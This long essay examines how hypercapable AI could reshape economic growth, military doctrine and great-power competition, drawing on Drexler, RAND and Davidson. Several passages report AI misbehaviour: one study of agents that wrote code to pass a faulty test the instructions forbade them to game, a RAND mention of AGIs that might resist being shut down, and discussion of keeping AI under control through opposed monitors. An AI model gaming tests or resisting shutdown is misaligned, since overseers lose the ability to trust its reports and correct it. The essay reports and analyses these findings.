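# What hypercapable AI would and would not change in economic competition, military doctrine and international relations

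## The familiar strategic picture of AI, and the radical one

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of national strategy because it affects states' wealth and military power. Strategists disagree about how deep the effect goes. On the familiar view, AI makes existing rivals somewhat richer and better armed without changing their goals. On a more radical view, AI could expand what a state can design, build and use so much and so quickly that its goals would change too. The word "hypercapable", for a world of that kind, comes from Eric Drexler, who became known in the 1980s for *Engines of Creation*, a book on nanotechnology. *About the Author* lists him as a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND.

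### Some terms of strategy

A strategic frame is the set of assumptions about resources, threats and goals from which a government reasons about its rivals. Officials seldom notice their own frame. If a finance ministry projects a rival's defence budget from its past growth and the navy plans a fleet from that projection, the two share a frame, even if they have never discussed it. Within a frame, the means of statecraft are the tools a state uses (wealth, force, diplomacy), and the ends are its goals (security, prosperity, status, control). New technology usually changes only the means. Railways moved armies faster, but governments continued to dispute the same provinces.

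The security dilemma explains how states that do not want a war can still end up arming against each other. One state builds missile batteries to protect itself. Its neighbour can count the batteries but cannot tell why they were built, so it plans for the worse case and arms too, which convinces the first state that it was right to worry. Both have then spent money without becoming safer. The dilemma is worst when the same equipment serves attack and defence, as much of AI does. For example, a system that finds flaws in software helps its owner to repair one network and to break into another.

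Deterrence means preventing an attack by making its expected loss exceed its expected gain. An attacker that expects to win a prize worth *G* with probability *p*, and to suffer a loss *C* with probability *q*, has reason to hold back when *qC* is larger than *pG*. A defender can lower *p* by making the attack likely to fail, or raise *q* and *C* by making punishment likely and severe. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, and therefore on forces that would survive a first attack and could retaliate (a second-strike capability). All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so an attacker that misjudges them can start a war that correct estimates would have prevented.

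### Five assumptions behind the familiar picture

Governments rarely list the assumptions behind their strategic picture of AI. Drexler, who opposes the prevailing picture, describes it in *Rethinking Our Options* as a pursuit of "obsolete goals", based on win/lose economic competition and offensive military advantage. In terms its defenders could accept, the picture has five parts.

1. Wealth grows slowly enough that shares matter most. At 3 per cent a year an economy needs about 23 years to double, so over any period a politician cares about, a state gets ahead mainly by holding more of the world's markets, resources and industry than its rival does. It counts relative gains, measured against the rival and not against its own starting point.
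2. AI multiplies existing military functions. Targeting gets quicker, logistics cheaper and drones more numerous, but the forces keep recognisable shapes and missions.
3. Governments can estimate rivals' strength years ahead. Warships take years to build and satellites can see factories, so planners get warning.
4. Nuclear retaliation stays secure. Enough submarines and mobile launchers would survive any first strike to make one suicidal.
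5. States' goals stay fixed. Whatever AI does to the tools, governments will want the same things in roughly the same order.

People can hold all five of these beliefs without having a low opinion of AI. A general who expects AI to halve the cost of an air campaign may still hold them, because the general is picturing incremental AI change, in which AI improves existing economic and military functions at a pace that institutions can follow. The language of competition is also deeply ingrained. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents even its case for resilience and risk management as advice on how to compete.

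The five assumptions are also separable. An economy could grow at an unprecedented rate while missile submarines stayed as hard to find as they are now, and a government that could no longer forecast its rival's arsenal might still want exactly what it wanted before. Evidence against one assumption doesn't count against the others unless someone shows that they are connected.

### Implementation capacity and the loop

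The radical picture starts with production and comes to weapons later. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler uses "implementation capacity" to mean the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and later adapt complex systems in large numbers. A hypercapable world is one in which AI has expanded this capacity enormously. Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* defines hypercapability as the ability to solve a very wide range of hard problems and apply the solutions quickly and on a large scale, "given coherent objectives". That condition matters because governments consist of departments that want different things, and Drexler admits in a note that coherent objectives are "problematic".

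Drexler's *The Platform* breaks the work into stages. As a hypothetical example, a coastal state wants a network of sensors and interceptors against drones. Design turns this goal into a specification with performance criteria, then generates and compares alternatives. At this stage, AI systems could ask officials what they need and propose hundreds of layouts. Development builds and tests prototypes and uses the results to correct the design. Production makes the equipment in quantity. Drexler expects robots to help with this, along with machinery that AI designs for a single purpose; he points to an existing type of assembly machine that can make more than 300 million units of one product a year and nothing else. Deployment covers transport, installation, integration and use. Adaptation begins when real drones arrive and the operators find out what the designers missed. Fixing a fault means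 choosing among possible changes, so adaptation leads back into design.

The loop also speeds itself up, because factories and AI systems are themselves products of the same five stages. Faster design yields better factories sooner. In Drexler's account, AI research is a collection of tasks, AI performs more and more of them, and the improved systems then speed up every stage for everything else. He rejects the image of a machine that rewrites its own mind. Growth models disagree widely about how much economic growth could follow.

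Any stage that stays slow limits how much the whole cycle can speed up. Suppose each of the five stages takes a year, and AI makes four of them ten times faster, but deployment still takes a year because of permits, training and local opposition. The cycle shrinks from five years to 1.4, which makes it only about three and a half times faster. Drexler replies that AI will often get around a bottleneck by splitting a job into parts that suit machines, replacing a whole process instead of patching it, or bypassing an inflexible organisation. This is plausible for software or a new factory, but it is harder to see how anyone could bypass a defence ministry, since the ministry is the customer.

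Drexler gives no dates for any of this, and he uses "AI can" to mean what AI can eventually do as it advances. But he suggests that once AI starts to drive changes in armed forces, those changes might take years instead of decades, or months in some scenarios. He concludes that national interests will shift, because he expects abundance and because no one can be sure who would win an AI race. In his view, a share of vast gains will look better than a gamble on dominance, and rivals can keep competing for now while they prepare a "late pivot" to verified defence. If he is right, the assumptions about shares and about forecasting rivals fail, which is part of the reason the assumption about fixed goals fails too.

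### Whether anyone can steer it

All this assumes that people can direct very capable AI. If a government's AI systems pursued their own goals, the government would face a new adversary, regardless of how the systems affected economic growth.

Drexler's argument that AI can be steered begins with the claim, in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, that intelligence is a resource and not an entity. People call a child intelligent for what the child can learn, and an adult intelligent for what the adult can do. Learning and doing always go together in humans, but AI developers can separate them. They train a model, test it, freeze it and deploy it, and the frozen model does not alter itself while it works. Operators can run millions of copies, combine them with other models and give each a narrow job. Drexler calls today's AI "a pool of resources" and sees no sign that it will condense into a single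 being.

Drexler also argues that high capability need not bring a persistent, unbounded goal with it. Animal intelligence comes with a drive for self-preservation because evolution selected animals for survival, whereas training selects AI models for performance on tasks. A model may reason about survival, or pursue a goal within a task, without a long-term goal organising all its behaviour. Drexler accepts the standard warning that a system with a persistent, unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, a tendency that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence.

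The rest of the argument concerns how AI systems are organised. Human institutions have put spacecraft on the Moon even though no single person understood the whole project, and Drexler would arrange AI in the same way. Competing models draft plans and criticise one another's; humans choose among the plans with AI advice; specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with set budgets and authority; others monitor the results. Because the critics and monitors have opposed roles, collusion is difficult, and people can trust the structure even if not every component is trustworthy. The idea goes back to his 2019 technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which agents are one class of product among many and AI progress does not depend on them.

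This is a good argument that steerable AI is possible, but the strategic picture also requires competing states to choose it. Drexler grants that powerful agents are possible and would pose security problems, but thinks their value is "surprisingly small" because other arrangements are equally capable. The argument looks weakest here. Staying ahead of a rival, unlike a Moon landing, has no end date or budget, and a commander who waits for humans to compare plans may lose to one who no longer does.

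Others doubt that human control would last. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints, or of systems a thousand times smarter than people in every field (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides further evidence, from experiments that gave current AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault, but some cheated by writing code that passed it, which the instructions forbade. Of agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Of agents in teams of 4 and 16, which shared a file recording each teammate's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round (133 of 408), when the file was still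 empty and they had no bad example to copy. A further experiment showed that the higher rate came from a sentence in the teams' instructions, which said in effect that any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When lone agents got that sentence along with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

This gives Drexler's proposal some support, since the surrounding arrangement affected the rate of cheating, and he proposes to design such arrangements. But an innocuous line of instruction raised the rate more than fourfold, and the instructions for a thousand-agent procurement office will contain many such lines. The teams had none of the opposed critics and monitors that Drexler prescribes, so his full design remains untested here. He lists reward hacking, the gaming of a measure of success in place of doing the task itself, among the remaining risks and classes it as a problem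 of engineering and governance. He may be right, but a radical strategy would still require someone to have solved it.

### What Drexler leaves open

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler sympathetically for more than a decade, wrote *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* as a guide to the essays. He warns that they are abstract and dense, and that readers tend to mistake their claims for simpler ones and then dismiss those. He also lists questions on which Drexler says little: when people would want agents even if they had plenty of powerful non-agentic AI, how concentrated the economy would become if only a few players could afford the largest models, and which of the many effects would come first. Drexler also says little about how a hypercapable world might go badly wrong, where the path branches, and what technical or policy work would be worth doing.

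The order in which AI's effects arrive may matter most for strategy. If AI made attacks cheap two years before it made defences easy to mass-produce, states would have to survive those two years with new weapons and old rules. The concentration of the new capacity may matter almost as much, because Drexler mostly writes as though governments would hold it, and at present companies do.

Drexler's forecasting record is another reason for caution. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* pointed to a comparison of seven futurists' thirty-year predictions from 1995. Drexler came last, having expected molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of frozen patients by 2026. Another commenter credited him with predicting in 1986 that a global hypertext system would exist within a decade. He has since almost stopped predicting when things will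 happen, which gives planners little help with timing.

### RAND's five hard problems

Drexler organises the subject by what AI would let people build, while Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND organised it by threat in a February 2025 paper. Mitre presented their scheme to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The testimony is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans.

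AGI might suddenly give one side a wonder weapon, such as a cyber strike so complete that the victim cannot strike back in kind. Systemic shifts would come more slowly, as adoption by many militaries changes the balance between hiding and finding, precision and mass, or central and decentralised command. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. AGI could also empower nonexperts by acting as a "malicious mentor" that coaches them through making a dangerous weapon. Some AGIs might be autonomous enough to count as actors on the world stage, and some of these artificial entities might resist being turned off. The AI race could itself create instability, because governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and a false belief could lead to a pre-emptive attack.

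The five assumptions of the familiar picture are all about states, and the scheme includes dangers they leave out. It also gives a separate heading to the runaway agent, which Drexler regards as avoidable. But the scheme lists only dangers. It omits abundance and the possibility that states might come to want different things, so a government could work through the whole list without changing its goals. The government also can't take the problems one at a time. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of Mitre's remarks, records a warning that progress on one problem may worsen another. For instance, locking away the strongest models would keep them from nonexperts but leave rival governments guessing what had been built.

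RAND and Drexler are closer in method than their categories suggest. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call timelines and technical routes uncertain, but accept AI that equals or exceeds human ability as a credible possibility, because a government that assumed otherwise would be "intellectually bankrupt" on the day such AI arrived. Mitre also wants contingency plans for events such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead, while Drexler's contingency is an opening for cooperation.

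### "Super Intelligence" in American official texts

In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, and Drexler uses the word in roughly that sense. The US government now uses it for artificial intelligence in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella reports that the order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents across the executive branch. The order gives Super Intelligence the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, and which would include a service that recommends films.

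*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period had run out by 6 December, when Giella still gave the definition in the order. Usage remains uneven. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. An American strategy document written after September 2026 that promises leadership in super intelligence may therefore mean leadership in AI of any kind, and its authors may hold all five familiar assumptions.

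## How fast economies could grow, and whether one country could outgrow the rest

American incomes have grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric light, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises recent work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, suggests that growth may have needed all those inventions just to stay at 2 per cent.

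The assumption that national shares matter most depends on growth staying near that pace. AI could break the pattern by turning labour into a product that an economy can manufacture, which no earlier invention did.

### From output to labour and back

An economy produces things with equipment, workers and ideas. It can turn some of its output into new equipment, but not into new workers. A rich country can buy every weaver a second loom this year, but it must wait about twenty years for more weavers. Extra looms add little once nobody is free to run them, so investment alone cannot sustain growth. AI and robots that could do all human physical and mental work would remove this obstacle. Factory owners could spend their profits on machine workers, whose output would pay for more machine workers.

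By itself, this loop makes an economy grow quickly but at a constant rate. If an economy of robots needs two years to build a copy of itself, it doubles every two years, whatever its size. The growth rate rises only if the larger economy also has more machine researchers that find better ways to build, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Economists call this superexponential growth.

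Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, uses a simple formula for it in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, then dY/dt = kY², where Y is output, t is time in years and k sets the strength of the feedback. With k = 0.01 and a starting output of 2, the economy at first grows by 2 per cent a year. It doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, and again after another 6.25. The equation gives infinite output in year 50, which no real economy could reach, because land, energy or materials would run short first.

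Now suppose two countries follow the same formula with the same k, and country A starts with twice the output of country B.

| Year | Output of A | Output of B | A divided by B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

A pulls ahead of B only because it started larger; its policies and technology are no better. If both had grown at the same constant rate, A would have stayed twice as large as B.

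### How much the bottlenecks take away

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect even AGI to speed up growth very much. Their main reason is bottlenecks, which hold back a whole economy as one slow stage holds back Drexler's production cycle. If 90 per cent of the work becomes instantaneous and the other 10 per cent does not change, the whole speeds up at most tenfold.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a more general version, in which they call the slow tasks "weak links". If machines become infinitely productive at work that accounts for a share s of the economy, they calculate that total output rises by a factor of

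(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, the extra work does not help at all. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. The tenfold limit is the case σ = 0.5, where the times for separate tasks add up. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. The table gives the resulting factors for three values of σ. Jones and Tonetti discuss software and cognitive work themselves, and the bottom row applies their formula to the 90 per cent case.

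| Work that machines do without limit | Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine tenths of all work | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

At their preferred value, free and unlimited thinking would make the economy less than a fifth larger. But the results in the bottom row range from less than threefold to a thousandfold, and nobody has measured σ in an economy where machines do most of the work. The formula also assumes that the remaining work does not change. If all the people and equipment from the automated nine tenths moved into the last tenth, and were as useful there as those already in it, total output would rise by a further factor of ten. Programmers would need time to retrain as electricians, but economies have moved most of their farmers into other work over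 several decades.

To study how automation might unfold, Jones and Tonetti first estimate that since 1950 machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

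Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward, with AI automating research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that case, the model has incomes becoming infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at half a per cent a year.

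These dates are not very reliable, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. This doubt does not affect the distinction between partial automation, which gives a finite gain, and complete automation, which has no such ceiling. Economists of bottlenecks and theorists of explosive growth agree on that distinction but disagree about how soon the last human tasks will be automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

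Better information about AI itself might not settle how fast economies could grow. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected expert forecasts and found that the experts' disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would progress.

Research has its own bottlenecks, which matter because Davidson's loop runs through research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. A small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines take a fifth of the spending, making them 10 per cent better makes research about 2 per cent faster. Further improvements have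 less effect unless the machines also take over more of the tasks. A drug company with excellent AI chemists, for example, would still have to wait to see whether its patients got better.

Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms forward. An attacker can do damage by breaking a single link, while an economy needs all of them working to gain from AI. A government might therefore be able to wreck a rival's payment system long before it could double its own output.

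### Whether the leader could leave everyone behind

If growth does accelerate, the gap between the two countries in the table becomes a political problem. Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, merely by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. He says he holds his conclusions lightly, and he considers four objections.

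First, the formula treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade grow together, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest.

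Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he puts the American share after a similar rise at about 70 per cent. Eight times the current 25 per cent would be 200 per cent, so the comparison makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and a ratio of 8 to 3 would be a share of 73 per cent. For its share to rise eightfold, Britain must also have started with less than an eighth of the world economy, so its rise is weak evidence about a country that already has a quarter. An alliance could pass half more easily, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than that. China might pass half instead if superintelligence required an enormous industrial build-out.

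But no country is self-sufficient. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if America cut itself off, it would have to work out how to build them. Davidson imagines a sudden break that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. If America had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterward, and with economies doubling every year or faster, the loss would not last long. America could also decouple gradually, or threaten to leave in order to get a trade deal that kept it on course to outgrow the others. The argument is weak in assuming that a break would hurt every country equally, because a country without the only supplier of a vital machine could lose far more than the country that has it.

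Davidson is most uncertain about technological diffusion, the spread of a technology through trade, copying, publication or theft. Followers can copy what leaders have to invent, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by including a graph of how performance rose with computation when it announced the model. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

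Ordinary commerce would also spread the technology. Suppose American companies have abundant machine intelligence, while most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are abroad. The companies would compete to sell that intelligence to, say, German manufacturers, and it would teach German workers to build robots in existing plants. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. The US government could forbid the sales, but that would make Americans poorer in the short run and might send the customers to Chinese suppliers.

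Davidson concludes that a leader with over half of world output could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks such an effort might come from a small group that seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. He thinks it is more likely to come from the United States and its allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states, and he regards the existing controls on AI chips as a start.

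In a discussion of the essay, one reader objected that a lead of months might be enough to stop the leaks. Spies and engineers who take products apart work at human speed. If AI sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress, and a rival that took six months to copy a product would end up with something long obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, since the secrets would be held in AI systems in a data centre and very few humans would know them.

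Davidson answered that followers would have AI as well, and that it ought to speed up copying from a sample as much as inventing from scratch. The reader replied that AI six months behind the frontier would be far too slow, and Davidson granted that this was plausible. Their remaining disagreement was over how fast robots and factories could multiply. If that takes years, the followers will obtain equally good AI in time to catch up, but if robots and factories double every few months, the leader may own more than half of the world's useful equipment before anyone else has comparable AI. Davidson also thought that firms such as ASML could bargain for a large share of the profits, since the leader would go faster with their help.

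The last objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson finds two answers convincing. A common ideology, such as democracy, might hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop half its economy from breaking away. But it would be hard for ideology to hold an alliance together while its members watched one another's shares change by the month.

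A country could also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have a vastly larger economy. If each country took resources in proportion to its output, relative shares would not change, but a temporary lead would become permanent. The leader's technology will eventually stop improving and others will catch up, but they could not get back the energy it had already claimed. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, though a state powerful enough to try might not feel bound by it.

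Davidson even considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and robots that could double every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. When he wrote the essay, he expected doubling to take about a year, so the same growth would take nine years and governments would have ample time to step in. He has since come to think that faster doubling is more plausible.

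This analysis leaves out military force. Whether rivals would let one country outgrow them depends on how strongly an expected shift in power tempts states to strike first.

### Export controls, markets and downloads

Accelerating growth would make delaying a rival matter more. At present, export controls, tariffs and access to markets are usually seen as ways to win a somewhat larger share of slowly growing wealth. If two otherwise equal economies, one a year behind the other, both grow steadily at 2 per cent, the laggard stays about 2 per cent smaller indefinitely. If both instead follow Davidson's formula, with k = 0.01 and a starting output of 2, the leader reaches 100 in year 49, when the laggard has only 50. A control that delayed a rival by a year would look futile to most trade economists, but it could leave that rival with half the leader's output.

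A government normally helps its companies sell abroad. If the product is machine intelligence, each sale raises national income now but helps the buyer catch up later. The government then has to choose between higher income and a larger share of the world economy, while its companies will choose the income.

On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration announced a new rule on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Chinese companies had been getting round earlier controls by renting computing power in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil, though American companies that run data centres there are exempt. Overseas data centres that supply Chinese firms with large amounts of computing power have 90 days to get a licence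 or face future restrictions. The rule also exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. A former Commerce Department official expected the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting any single company would.

The same rule formally ended a Biden-era system of worldwide licences, which the Commerce Department had said in early 2025 it would not enforce. In the nearly two years between that announcement and the rule, billions of dollars' worth of chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, AsiaOne reports. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also had permission to sell some older Hopper chips directly to China. It sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth there in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

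This falls far short of the coordinated effort that Davidson thinks necessary. The Commerce Department, which runs export controls, let it be known that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. Four agencies had wanted to blacklist a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, but Commerce had not. Trump said one camp wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup with China", and he called both views acceptable. He announced the rule days before he was to meet Xi Jinping, and he has threatened restrictions before past meetings. A control used for bargaining may not last long enough to determine which economy outgrows the other.

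Models are harder to control than chips because a model is a file. Chinese developers publish many of theirs with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

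So technology moves in both directions between the United States and China. Washington restricts the chips that China needs to train models, while American firms run models trained in China. These models trail the best American ones by some months. Davidson's critic would call that gap decisive, but a company that wants a cheap customer service assistant hardly notices it. If the best AI stays expensive and the second-best is free, a leader can keep its advantage in research and still lose much of the market for everyday uses.

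### Inventing first or adopting widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would put those everyday uses at the centre. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains most, even if others invent it. Such technologies, which include electricity and computing, raise productivity in almost every sector but take decades to do so. He disagrees with the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting monopoly profits while its lead lasts.

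Ding's cases fit his argument well. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, the most glamorous science-based industry of the time, but the United States overtook the other powers. Ding credits its wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and its schools, which trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan seemed about to pass the United States because it was strong in semiconductors and consumer electronics. It did not, which Ding attributes to American firms across the economy being better at putting computers to use.

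If this holds for AI, a government should care less about a few months' lead at the frontier and more about training people and helping hospitals, builders and small firms use existing models. Export controls would matter less than their supporters think. American companies' use of Chinese models would be both a security concern and an economic strength.

Davidson's argument that early leads grow seems to point the other way, but it differs from Ding's mainly on timescale. The transitions Ding studied all took decades, long enough for inventions to cross borders and for differences in engineering education to determine the outcome. If AI systems supplied the engineering skill, adoption could take years, and the inventor's head start would cover a larger share of the transition. Even then, an inventing country whose own economy adopted AI slowly would not reach the half of world output that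 Davidson requires. The first inventor would reliably win only if adoption were very fast at home and very slow abroad, and no earlier general-purpose technology has combined the two.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, published in July 2025, leaves the question open. Pavel, Ke and colleagues interviewed 26 people, mostly AI experts, and built eight scenarios that differ in whether one actor or several develop AGI and in who gains from it. They chose the scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood.

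| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither the United States nor its adversaries | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

The United States gains in two scenarios. In the first, companies in several countries build AGI, but America and its allies adopt it faster and together deny chips to their rivals. In the second, The New '90s, AI favours attackers, so the US government takes direct control of development. Other countries build comparable systems more than a year later and deploy applications years later, while American science and industry surge ahead.

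China's gains depend less on being the first to invent something. Cold War 2 counts as a gain for America's adversaries because both sides have equally capable AI, so the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins by commercialising AI and integrating it into society, using industrial robots at home and exporting surveillance systems. Meanwhile, the United States struggles with unemployment and disinformation and turns to protectionism. This is close to Ding's thesis, with an authoritarian government as the better adopter.

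In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to copy. Companies, criminals and political extremists all get it, and every state grows weaker. In The AGI Coup, states also lose their power, even though development is concentrated. In The Corked Bottle, a serious accident leads to a treaty, which the United States and China both evade. In the last scenario, a war ends development.

Pavel and colleagues admit that they do not know whether technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage or whether a fast follower could gain just as much. Their scheme also measures every gain relative to someone else. They mention that the United States and its adversaries might both gain against the rest of the world, but they count this among the scenarios in which one side comes out ahead. The scheme has no category for a future in which everyone becomes ten times richer and nobody's share changes, so it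 is of little use for asking whether a much larger economy would weaken the motive to fight over shares.

### The economy at the end of 2026

Some parts of Davidson's loop are already operating, most visibly inside AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae (2026), citing the company's securities filing, reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level.

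A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is very fast, but the tenfold rule applies here too. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 35 per cent faster. The large gains would come as the share approached 100 per cent.

Investment is also rising steeply. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to 740 billion dollars in 2026, up from about 410 billion the year before, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). In Davidson's account, machine labour earns the money that buys more machine labour, but at present much of the money comes from elsewhere. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Until AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion,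 the loop depends on investors who are willing to wait for returns.

The wider economy looks ordinary. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026 and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but estimates that construction tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the trend would predict, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). AI's most visible effect on the American labour market so far may therefore be the additional construction jobs.

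In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's projections, explosive growth and permanent bottlenecks look the same for the next 75 years, so unremarkable statistics in 2026 cannot distinguish between them. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* similarly argues that language models have been in commercial use so briefly that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data. The faster projection is easier to test because it starts from growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the long-run American rate, and passes 6 per cent by 2030. If growth is still near 2 per cent then, the idea that the whole economy is about to behave like the computer industry will be harder to defend.

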